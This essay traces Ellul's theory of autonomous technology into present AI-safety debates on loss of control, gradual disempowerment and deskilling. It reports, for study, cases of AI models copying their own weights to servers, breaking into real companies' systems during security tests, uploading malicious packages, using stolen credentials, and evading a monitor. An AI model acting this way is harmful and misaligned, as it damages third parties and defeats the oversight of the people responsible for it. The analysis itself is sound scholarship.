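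Ellul drew very different conclusions. In *Violence* (1969) he argued that violence belongs to the world of necessity, breeds more violence and frees nobody. He put his hope in awareness and in the refusal to use power. His theory also gives an assassin no reason to expect success, since it implies that no researcher is indispensable and others would soon make the same discoveries. He thought a general war might end technological society, but he didn't recommend one. *The New Atlantis* calls it unjust to label Ellul a doomsayer, given his other writings. Still, *The Technological Society* offers so little hope of reform that an angry reader could find support in it for giving up on politics.

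The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to intelligent machines, quoted part of the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage there before he saw that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the bombings murderous, but in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he reprinted the passage and admitted that its reasoning had some merit.

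In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. Either a small elite keeps control of the machines, or people let the machines decide more and more because their decisions give better results. In the second case, society eventually becomes so complicated, and people so dependent on the machines, that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In this modern form of Butler's argument about dependence, people lose control without handing over power on purpose and without any machine seizing it.

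Joy most feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves. He proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies, and was encouraged by the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He did not mention Ellul.

Ellul influenced Kaczynski, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, and Joy took the quotation from Kurzweil. But little of Ellul's thinking reached Joy this way. The quoted passage assumes machines that outperform people at everything, which Ellul did not expect. Ellul's more distinctive claim, that nobody can reform the system from within, appears elsewhere in Kaczynski's manifesto, and Joy's faith in treaties suggests that Joy didn't believe it.

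### Later relatives

In "The Future of Humanity" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for his work on superintelligence, proposed that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He called this the "technological completion conjecture". He does not seem to have based it on Ellul, Winner or Postman.

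The conjecture is also much weaker than Ellul's thesis. Bostrom gives no date, and he doesn't claim that a society must use whatever it can build. He also doesn't have to assume that anything compels people to develop a technology, because a small chance adds up over a long time. If the chance that somebody develops a certain technology is 20 per cent in every century, the chance that it is developed within twenty centuries is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. This assumes that refusing never gets easier. If the chance halves each century, perhaps because a ban becomes a habit, the total never exceeds about 35 per cent.

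"Meditations on Moloch" (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is closer to Ellul in spirit. Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, is Alexander's name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter for a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use one, they earn $700 each. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off. Once 301 farmers have done so, each of them earns only $699, less than when everyone used a filter, but would still lose money by switching it back on.

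Ellul had made a cruder version of this argument when he claimed that manufacturers must adopt their rivals' methods or lose. Alexander doesn't mention Ellul, Winner or Postman. He draws on game theory, a poem by Allen Ginsberg and Bostrom's book on superintelligence. He hopes that people will build a superintelligence that shares their values and let it end such competition. This remedy would have appalled Ellul, who would have seen it as one more technique for managing the effects of earlier ones.

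In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can't fully control an advanced AI. He objects that researchers are trying to solve the control problem without first establishing that it has a solution. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a simple program for noughts and crosses can be completely controlled. Ellul could have agreed about the program and still held that the society producing such programs was out of control. Yampolskiy collects dozens of definitions of the control problem. Turing and Wiener appear in one, credited with seeing the problem early, but Ellul, Winner and Postman appear in none.

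Allan Dafoe, who explained technological change as a result of military and economic selection, is an exception. His 2015 article discusses both Ellul and Winner, and he later led research on AI governance at Oxford and then at Google DeepMind.

### How much does AI safety owe to Ellul?

Ellul seems to have had fairly little influence on AI safety. The field's central ideas are that a learning machine may escape its maker's control, that it may pursue a badly chosen purpose, and that it may design its own successors. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good had set these out by 1965, and nothing suggests that any of them relied on Ellul. His clearest influence, through Dafoe, is on the study of how competition limits the choices of companies and states.

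Ellul may have had more influence than citations show, but nobody can say how much. Many American students read *The Technological Society* in the 1960s and 1970s, and people often pick up an idea from a teacher or a film without knowing where it came from.

The opposite mistake is to count an earlier writer as an influence on people who discovered him only after they held similar views. IFLScience, a popular science website, reports that Butler's letter spread on social media after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it. Someone already worried about AI might enjoy the letter and start quoting it, but they didn't get the worry from Butler.

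If Alexander reached his view of competition without reading Ellul, their similar conclusions are slight evidence that both are right. But both start with rivals who can't make a binding agreement, so the similarity isn't evidence of how often real rivals are in that position.

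## Is an AI system escaping control the danger that Ellul described?

People who fear that AI will escape control may mean one of two things. A particular system might act against its builders' wishes and resist correction. Or companies and governments might keep building and adopting AI in a process that nobody steers, even if every system does what its owner asks. Ellul described this second danger and dismissed the rebellious machine as a myth, whereas most AI safety research is about systems that might defy their builders.

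Both fears arise because it is hard to aim at what one wants and easy to aim at something that usually goes with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, people rated a system's answers, and training on their ratings made the system better at convincing them but no better at being right. Schools that teach to the test go wrong in a similar way. The researchers still wanted the coin, so they could see that the training had failed. But parents who have come to mean high scores by "a good education" will think their school has succeeded.

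### Bostrom's superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned about machines that would greatly outperform people in virtually every kind of thinking. As Heystee summarizes the argument, people have power over other animals because of their greater general intelligence, so machines with even more of it would have a similar power over people. Bostrom thought such machines were possible because evolution had already produced general intelligence, and human programmers could probably do it more efficiently. Computers already had some advantages, such as faster calculation and communication. He thought people should prepare for superintelligence early, though he didn't claim it was close.

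In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose job is to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory, without any hostility to people. The example illustrates what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and very hard to reach once the machine is switched off. A machine that plans well enough will therefore tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not prevent this, because a machine that has to make only a million paperclips might never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and might go on using resources to check.

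He considered two kinds of protection. People could limit what the machine can do, for example by physically confining it, or give it goals that agree with human values.

Like Ellul's technique, the paperclip machine disregards everything except efficiency. But it has a single, fixed goal, whereas Ellul thought modern society kept improving its means after losing sight of its ends.

### What counts as losing control?

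Governments and researchers now often use the broader term "loss of control", but they don't agree on its meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several definitions and finds them too different to yield a common one. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the term means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to a power company's computers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers more broadly to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

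Both definitions are about AI systems and leave open what people want control for. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who can't cook, they point out, will stay hungry even after a great harvest. They think control has four requirements:

- People can set their goals and change them.
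- They can see what is happening, decide what to do and act on it.
- They have enough means to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and machines working for them pursue compatible goals.

If any of these fails, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check can no longer decide cases reliably, even though the programs that produced the evidence control nothing.

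Chin and colleagues conclude that people have long been able to lose control in this sense. This sounds like Ellul, but their account always requires saying who has lost control and at what level, because people can fail at a minor goal and still achieve more important ones. The court is less able to achieve its goals than before, while a forger may be more able to. Ellul's claim is about society as a whole and doesn't allow for such differences.

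Much of the research focuses on AI systems that actively undermine human control. The safety report's section on loss of control deals with such systems. Only a footnote covers passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer control it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also excludes the passive kind. It reviews 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that a power-seeking system might have, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured a property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

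Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood. They found some evidence for most of the properties, but no study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict doesn't cover the systems that caused trouble in 2026.

### Heystee's case against Bostrom

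Heystee argues that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American organization that has warned about "rogue" AI, have misunderstood the danger. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way of making it serve them again. If technique is autonomous, as Ellul claimed, a society organized for efficiency already fits that description. Heystee does not call such a society rogue, though, because it does not openly frustrate people as a rogue machine would. It trains them as accountants, physicians or factory workers and persuades them that efficiency will help them get what they want, so most contribute willingly.

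The distinction is useful, but as with reverse adaptation, a loss of control is hard to prove when people contribute willingly. Heystee must mean that society acts against the purposes people would have chosen freely, but the paper relies on Ellul here and adds no evidence of what those purposes would have been.

One of Heystee's three charges is that Bostrom and the Center look for an identifiable machine. Confining a superintelligence requires a particular machine to confine, but technique is at work in every school, hospital and office, so "there is no machine that we could switch off".

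This is true of technique, but it doesn't show that Bostrom made a mistake, because the specific danger he described can exist alongside a broader one. Developers can withdraw or retrain a misbehaving model, but nobody can do that to a society's drive for efficiency. Bostrom feared that a machine might one day be able to stop its makers from switching it off, which would make it more like technique. A model that copied itself to other computers could also become hard to switch off. In one laboratory study that the safety report describes, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers when given the chance. In early 2026 the report still judged that models could not reliably take all the steps this would require in the outside world, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

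Heystee also objects that Bostrom and the Center assume people can still redirect the development of AI. Heystee argues that image recognition and language processing arose because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle, and that AI will keep developing for similar reasons, whoever calls for a pause. The growth of data helps explain why people wanted image recognition, but not how they used it. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition software, while many other cities kept buying it.

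Safety writers recognize the pressure to go faster. Heystee notes that the Center does too, citing six pages of its 2023 report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Many of these writers hope that rules or agreements can relieve the pressure, whereas Heystee expects such efforts to have a marginal effect at best. Yet Heystee's paper ends by insisting that people must urgently address the technology that is already out of control, which would be pointless if nobody could redirect it.

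Heystee's main objection is that Bostrom and the Center place the danger in the future, as if people were in control of their machines now. But even if people no longer direct their machines, a later catastrophe would be just as bad and still worth worrying about.

If Heystee is right about the present, that probably makes Bostrom's danger greater. Suppose five companies each release one new system a year, and a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if its makers test it thoroughly and a 4 per cent chance if they don't. If all five test, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If competition, a process that nobody steers, makes all five skip the tests, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁵, or over 18 per cent, which is nearly four times as high.

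Heystee defers to the experts on how likely a rogue superintelligence is and does not want to dismiss their concerns. That reduces the third charge to a worry that warnings about the future distract people from the present and persuade them that they are still in control. The narrow definitions lend this worry some support, because a researcher who studies only systems that resist people will leave out whatever people do to themselves.

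### Models that broke into real systems

In 2023 Heystee wrote that no particular machine had yet "defiantly resisted us in a significant way". Then, in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the first, on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that its models had entered real systems too.

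Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. All four happened in exercises where the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it did. In one case, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target because their names were similar, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

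Anthropic initially put most of the blame on the faulty set-up, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its view after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Another model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Faulty set-up can't explain a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions there after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

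These cases bear mainly on the fear of a machine that defies its makers, and they support a mild version of it. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four cases. The models pursued their tasks too single-mindedly, as Wiener had feared machines would, and showed no sign of wanting to be free of people. In a small instance of instrumental convergence, however, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. Like any developer, Anthropic has an interest in making its models look controllable, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent research group, investigate.

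The cases also fill part of the gap that Uuk and colleagues found in laboratory studies, because they involved damage to real systems. But they are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the models were running without their usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something.

Whether people lost control in the Mythos 5 case depends on the definition:

| People have lost control if | The Mythos 5 case |
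|---|---|
| regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| they can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | In part: Anthropic could retrain the model or shut it down, but had failed to direct it |
| they can't reliably achieve their own goals | Yes for the security company, which wanted to keep its database private |
| something acts against human purposes and there is no obvious way to correct it | No for the model, though a follower of Ellul would say yes for the society that built it |

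Anthropic could have stopped the models at any time, but it found the break-ins only by searching its records afterwards. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was ample time to intervene if anyone had noticed. The company discovered one January incident only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. It then searched roughly 481 million records. It also tested new monitoring programs on the old records, and one kind missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

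Retraining seems to have helped, though not enough. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic can't say how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

The incidents reveal less about the process Ellul described. The companies found a fault and began changing what had caused it, which is the kind of feedback he thought the technological system lacked. But Anthropic also wrote that safety and security work has to mature faster than the models' abilities, and gave this as a reason to support a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing development. A company that felt free to set its own pace would have less need for such coordination.

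### People who act like machines

In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Gabriel Azaïs draws on Ellul to argue that AI makes people behave like machines more than it replaces them. To automate a diagnosis or a court decision, engineers first have to break it down into tasks that a computer can perform, and people then come to see their own thinking as a series of tasks. Talk of superintelligence hides this from them by moving the loss of control that Ellul saw in the present to a future so fantastic that nobody can do anything about it. Azaïs quotes Ellul's advice to look for technology's independence in developments that nobody planned rather than in an "uprising of the robots".

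Azaïs also argues that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, because a technique is a way of getting a result and such a machine would have no user who wants a result. If so, a rogue AI would fall outside Ellul's theory and could not be its most extreme case. That seems right about the machine, but the argument leaves out the people who built it. They might well have done so to keep up with their rivals, as Ellul would have expected.

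The philosopher Nolen Gertz reached a similar view in the magazine Commonweal in 2023. Gertz argues that people who ask how to align AI with human values overlook that present human values, above all efficiency, gave rise to AI. If people value an essay only as a step towards a degree, and a degree only as a step towards a job, a student who lets ChatGPT write the essay is acting sensibly. Gertz's other example is Hollywood, where studios might replace a roomful of writers with one person who edits a program's output. But the writers evidently hadn't come to see themselves as an inferior kind of machine, since they went on strike that year and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI.

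AI may make people behave more like machines or less. Job applicants fill their CVs with the keywords they expect a program to look for, which fits what Azaïs describes. But older software made people fit their affairs into boxes and codes, while a language model can read an ordinary letter. Someone could write to a tax office in their own words, which is less machine-like than having to choose between numbered categories.

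Azaïs treats the intelligent machine as a myth. That is harder to maintain now that models have worked for many hours without supervision and broken into real companies. Even if the machine isn't a myth, Azaïs could be right that the idea of it distracts people, and Heystee has the same worry. Neither tests this, and a warning about a future machine could equally make people more alert to what present ones do. A survey could ask people how much they worry about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, before and after they read such a warning. But people who had gradually come to think of their own judgment as a set of tasks might not notice any harm to report.

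## Could people lose control to AI without any system rebelling?

Even if every AI system did what its operators asked, people might still lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. It is probably closer to Ellul's theory than any other current theory of AI risk, because it doesn't depend on anyone plotting or any machine resisting. The paper doesn't cite Ellul or Postman, though, and its nearest link to either is Dafoe's article on technological determinism.

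### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues take a more cheerful view of the present than Ellul did. They think that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly, and they give two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law willingly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

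Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike cuts wages by a quarter. Revenue falls by 20 units, a loss that is hard for the government to ignore. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply 90 of the 100 units and taxes on wages only 10, the same strike costs the government 2.5 units. The strikers are as angry and united as before, but the government has much less reason to give in.

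The main real example is states that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states. They find that governments with little need for taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. It still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so it is only a partial test. Even so, it suggests that good institutions can survive some weakening of the conditions that produced them.

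David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." History suggests that it can still get very bad. American planters needed the labour of the people they enslaved, yet slavery lasted for more than two centuries. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, and enslaved people who refused risked being whipped. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour. They argue only that this reliance sets a limit, because a system that can't keep its people alive eventually collapses.

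Pensioners are a problem for the theory. Most do no paid work, yet rich countries spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working children and that every worker expects to retire one day. Both points are true, and neither would hold if hardly anyone worked. Still, the example suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody is buying.

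### How the drift would spread

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become a better substitute for human thinking in nearly every task, which would leave people with no other work to move to. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of national income has been around 60 per cent for over a century. If wages disappear, most people will lose their power to decide what companies make.

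Competition drives the change, much as it does in Ellul's account. A company that requires a human to approve each decision will lose to one that doesn't. The process can also begin before AI is ready to do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop paying for training in it, and the shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on state payments, while AI companies and their machines direct a growing share of the economy to uses that have little to do with anyone's needs. In the severe one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because automated businesses outbid them.

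The argument about culture is more original. Customs and beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to disappear with those people. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval sect that he described as believing in no violence and no sex. They are an imperfect example, because a crusade and the Inquisition contributed greatly to their disappearance, but the general point is reasonable. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even while it ruined its human followers.

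This has already happened on a small scale. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. People could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. This did little damage, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

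Governments would change for similar reasons. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and a ruler who antagonizes the army may lose its support. Automated police and weapons would weaken both restraints. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so they would have less power over it just when they needed more. Ellul's example of the kitchen grinder shows the same pattern, with the solution to one problem creating the next.

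This part of the argument shows less than it may seem to, because Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the links between institutions favour neither good nor bad results. A corrupt economy can buy control of a state, but a healthy state can also restrain an economy. Since Kulveit and colleagues also believe that institutions serve people fairly well today, the links should at first help institutions to keep doing so. Whether the links later do the opposite depends on which institution weakens first and how quickly the others respond.

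### Erosion of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about rivalry between states, describes the same danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. In the paper's account, companies first let AI write e-mails, then manage projects, and eventually supervise departments and supply chains too large for any person to follow. Work speeds up, so people need more AI to keep pace. They end up as "passengers in an autonomous economy" who have lost the skills to take over again and would lose their livelihoods if they halted the systems.

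They likewise argue that a government could remove AI from its military defences only by risking defeat by a rival. Control passes to the machines through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money.

Nobody can shut down the power grid without immense harm, but people who depend on electricity still choose their power stations, so the comparison with AI is less worrying than it is meant to be. Dependence becomes a loss of control only if people also lose the ability to judge how the system runs. The claim about lost skills therefore matters more than the claim about the harm of a shutdown, and it is easier to test.

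### What is new since Ellul

Both papers repeat much of Ellul's argument without his vocabulary. In their accounts, as in his, nobody intends the result, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people, which is very close to Ellul's idea of automatism. They also fear that people will lose their usual means of correcting mistakes, a concern similar to Ellul's complaint that the technological system lacks feedback.

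Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Ellul about when and why people lose control. Ellul thought they had lost it by 1954, when factories, armies and ministries still employed millions of people. Kulveit and colleagues think that employment has kept institutions tolerable. Both could be partly right, since a trade union can win higher pay without having any say in what the factory makes. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, Ellul overlooked the workers' main source of power, and AI is a new kind of threat rather than the latest technique.

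Their cause is also more specific than his. If a method only makes workers more productive, employers still need them, so the argument doesn't apply to tractors or typewriters. It also fails if AI never becomes able to do all essential work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. The pace of AI in 2026 makes that assumption easier to accept. But if machines still couldn't do a few essential jobs, the people who could do them would have a strong bargaining position, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they might capture most of the gains.

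Ellul offered hardly any practical remedies, while these papers offer many. Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds:

- Measure people's influence, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how complicated laws are becoming.
- Limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates.
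- Strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- Study how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human ends, which they admit nobody yet knows how to do.

They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind others. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

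To counter the erosion of control, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better AI forecasts and a legal duty for AI agents to be loyal to the people they serve. Neither seems to address the problem. A manager may learn from a good forecast that the company will fail unless it automates, and a loyal agent will help it do so.

Another of their proposals, intended to share wealth and power, fits much better. A state could give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or rent out. People could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour. The effect would depend largely on whether the government could build new data centres that needed no keys.

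### Would the owners lose control too?

The objection argued in most detail is that somebody will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest it for them. The heads of governments and AI companies would also keep their formal powers. A small group would probably become extremely powerful, which would be bad for everyone else but would leave some people in charge. The notes put the chance that everybody loses power, despite well-aligned AI, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

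Duvenaud has replied that legal ownership and a title don't guarantee control, using a historical comparison that Wilbin quotes. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

The history is less gradual than this suggests. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688 after an invading army landed. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, namely manufacturers and bankers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that today's owners may be replaced, but weak evidence that there will be no human owners.

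Most people would have lost their influence either way, so the difference may not matter much to them, but Ellul's thesis depends on it. If a few dozen people could redirect the whole process and chose not to, technique would not be autonomous, and the remedy would be to take power away from them.

Voters have legal power as well, and could use it to tax the owners. Duvenaud doubts this would be stable. If most people lived on state payments, they could get richer only by pressing the government to pay their group more, so many would become full-time activists. Governments would then have a motive to reduce citizens' power, and would no longer need their work. He is guessing about how people would behave, and most pensioners, who are in a similar position, don't become full-time activists.

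### Would anyone notice in time?

Truthful and loyal AI systems could warn users who were losing control. One question in the notes is why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would keep competing after honest AI advisers had told them that it led to a loss of control. Their small number and repeated dealings with each other could make an agreement easier to reach, and AI could help them negotiate it and check that it was being kept.

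Duvenaud regards this as the best reason for hope, but he sees two obstacles. People can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate, as Europe's governments did before the First World War. Governments may also deny ordinary citizens an AI that is entirely on their side, because it could help them organize against the government. The two states in the arms race also face the first obstacle. Advice doesn't change their incentives, but AI that made cheating easier to detect would.

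A slow process should at least leave time to react. The notes argue that it makes sense to leave much of the work until the problem has begun, because people will understand it far better then. France dealt with road deaths this way.

But road deaths were easy to count, while the early signs of losing control to AI may look like good news. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Anyone who judged by wages would be reassured for years before the collapse. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about lost skills, waiting also makes it harder to turn back.

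People might also stop wanting to turn back, which would be another case of reverse adaptation. To make the best case for a theory they treat as doubtful, the notes describe a scenario in which people profit from handing over control and gradually adopt beliefs that justify it. They come to think that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as theirs, and they choose assistants that play down the risks. They could still get an honest warning, but few would ask for one.

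Handing over control might be a good thing. People are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a wiser, well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also says that some forms of disempowerment might look like utopia, though it is very uncertain how likely any of them are. Chin and colleagues argue that people can be in control without controlling an AI, as long as they can still set, change and achieve their goals. The ability to change goals deserves particular attention, because a family that is delighted with its automated household loses nothing until it wants something different and can't get it.

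### Do people hand over their judgment?

Postman expected people to let computers judge for them and to stop feeling responsible, a change known as the agentic shift. Researchers have begun to test something close to this in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

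They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, according to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every doctor had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

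The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have changed between the two periods. The researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways, and the clinics may have been busier. It is also puzzling that in the later period doctors using the AI found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had managed alone a few months before. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the patients differed, the tool caused less of the drop than it seems.

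The study also doesn't show that the doctors had forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that people who constantly use such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without them. Such a change of habit might wear off after a few weeks without AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

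Two randomized experiments avoid the problem of comparing different periods. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw sound suggestions throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent. If all the doctors had ignored the suggestions, the two groups would have scored about the same, so at least some were relying on the AI. The trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none, because every doctor received some advice.

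Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, also published in 2025. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same pupils scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. So reliance depends partly on how companies design the tool, and schools can choose between designs.

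In a more speculative paper, *Totalitarian Technics*, Brosnahan (2025) draws on Mumford to argue that AI scribes, which record and summarize a doctor's conversation with a patient, may turn doctors into operators of a machine. But Brosnahan accepts that much depends on whether doctors spend the time saved with patients or hospitals fill it with more appointments. Settling that would require data from hospitals.

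### From doctors to societies

Doctors can lose skill without leaving patients worse off. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 of 100 examinations before they have AI. Once they have come to rely on it, they find them in 34 of 100 with AI and 22 of 100 without it. Patients as a group are then better off as long as doctors use AI in more than half of examinations.

But the hospital now depends more on the tool. Switching it off would at first have meant 6 fewer findings per 100 examinations, and now it would mean 12 fewer. This is the mechanism Hendrycks and colleagues describe, on the scale of one department. The hospital can still reverse it by having doctors work regularly without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

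Experiments on individuals can test whether people defer to a machine and get worse at working alone, but not whether governments will stop listening to citizens whose taxes they no longer need. Either could happen without the other. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, and no country has lost control of anything as a result. Every doctor in a country might keep their skills and still have no influence, because no hospital would employ them.

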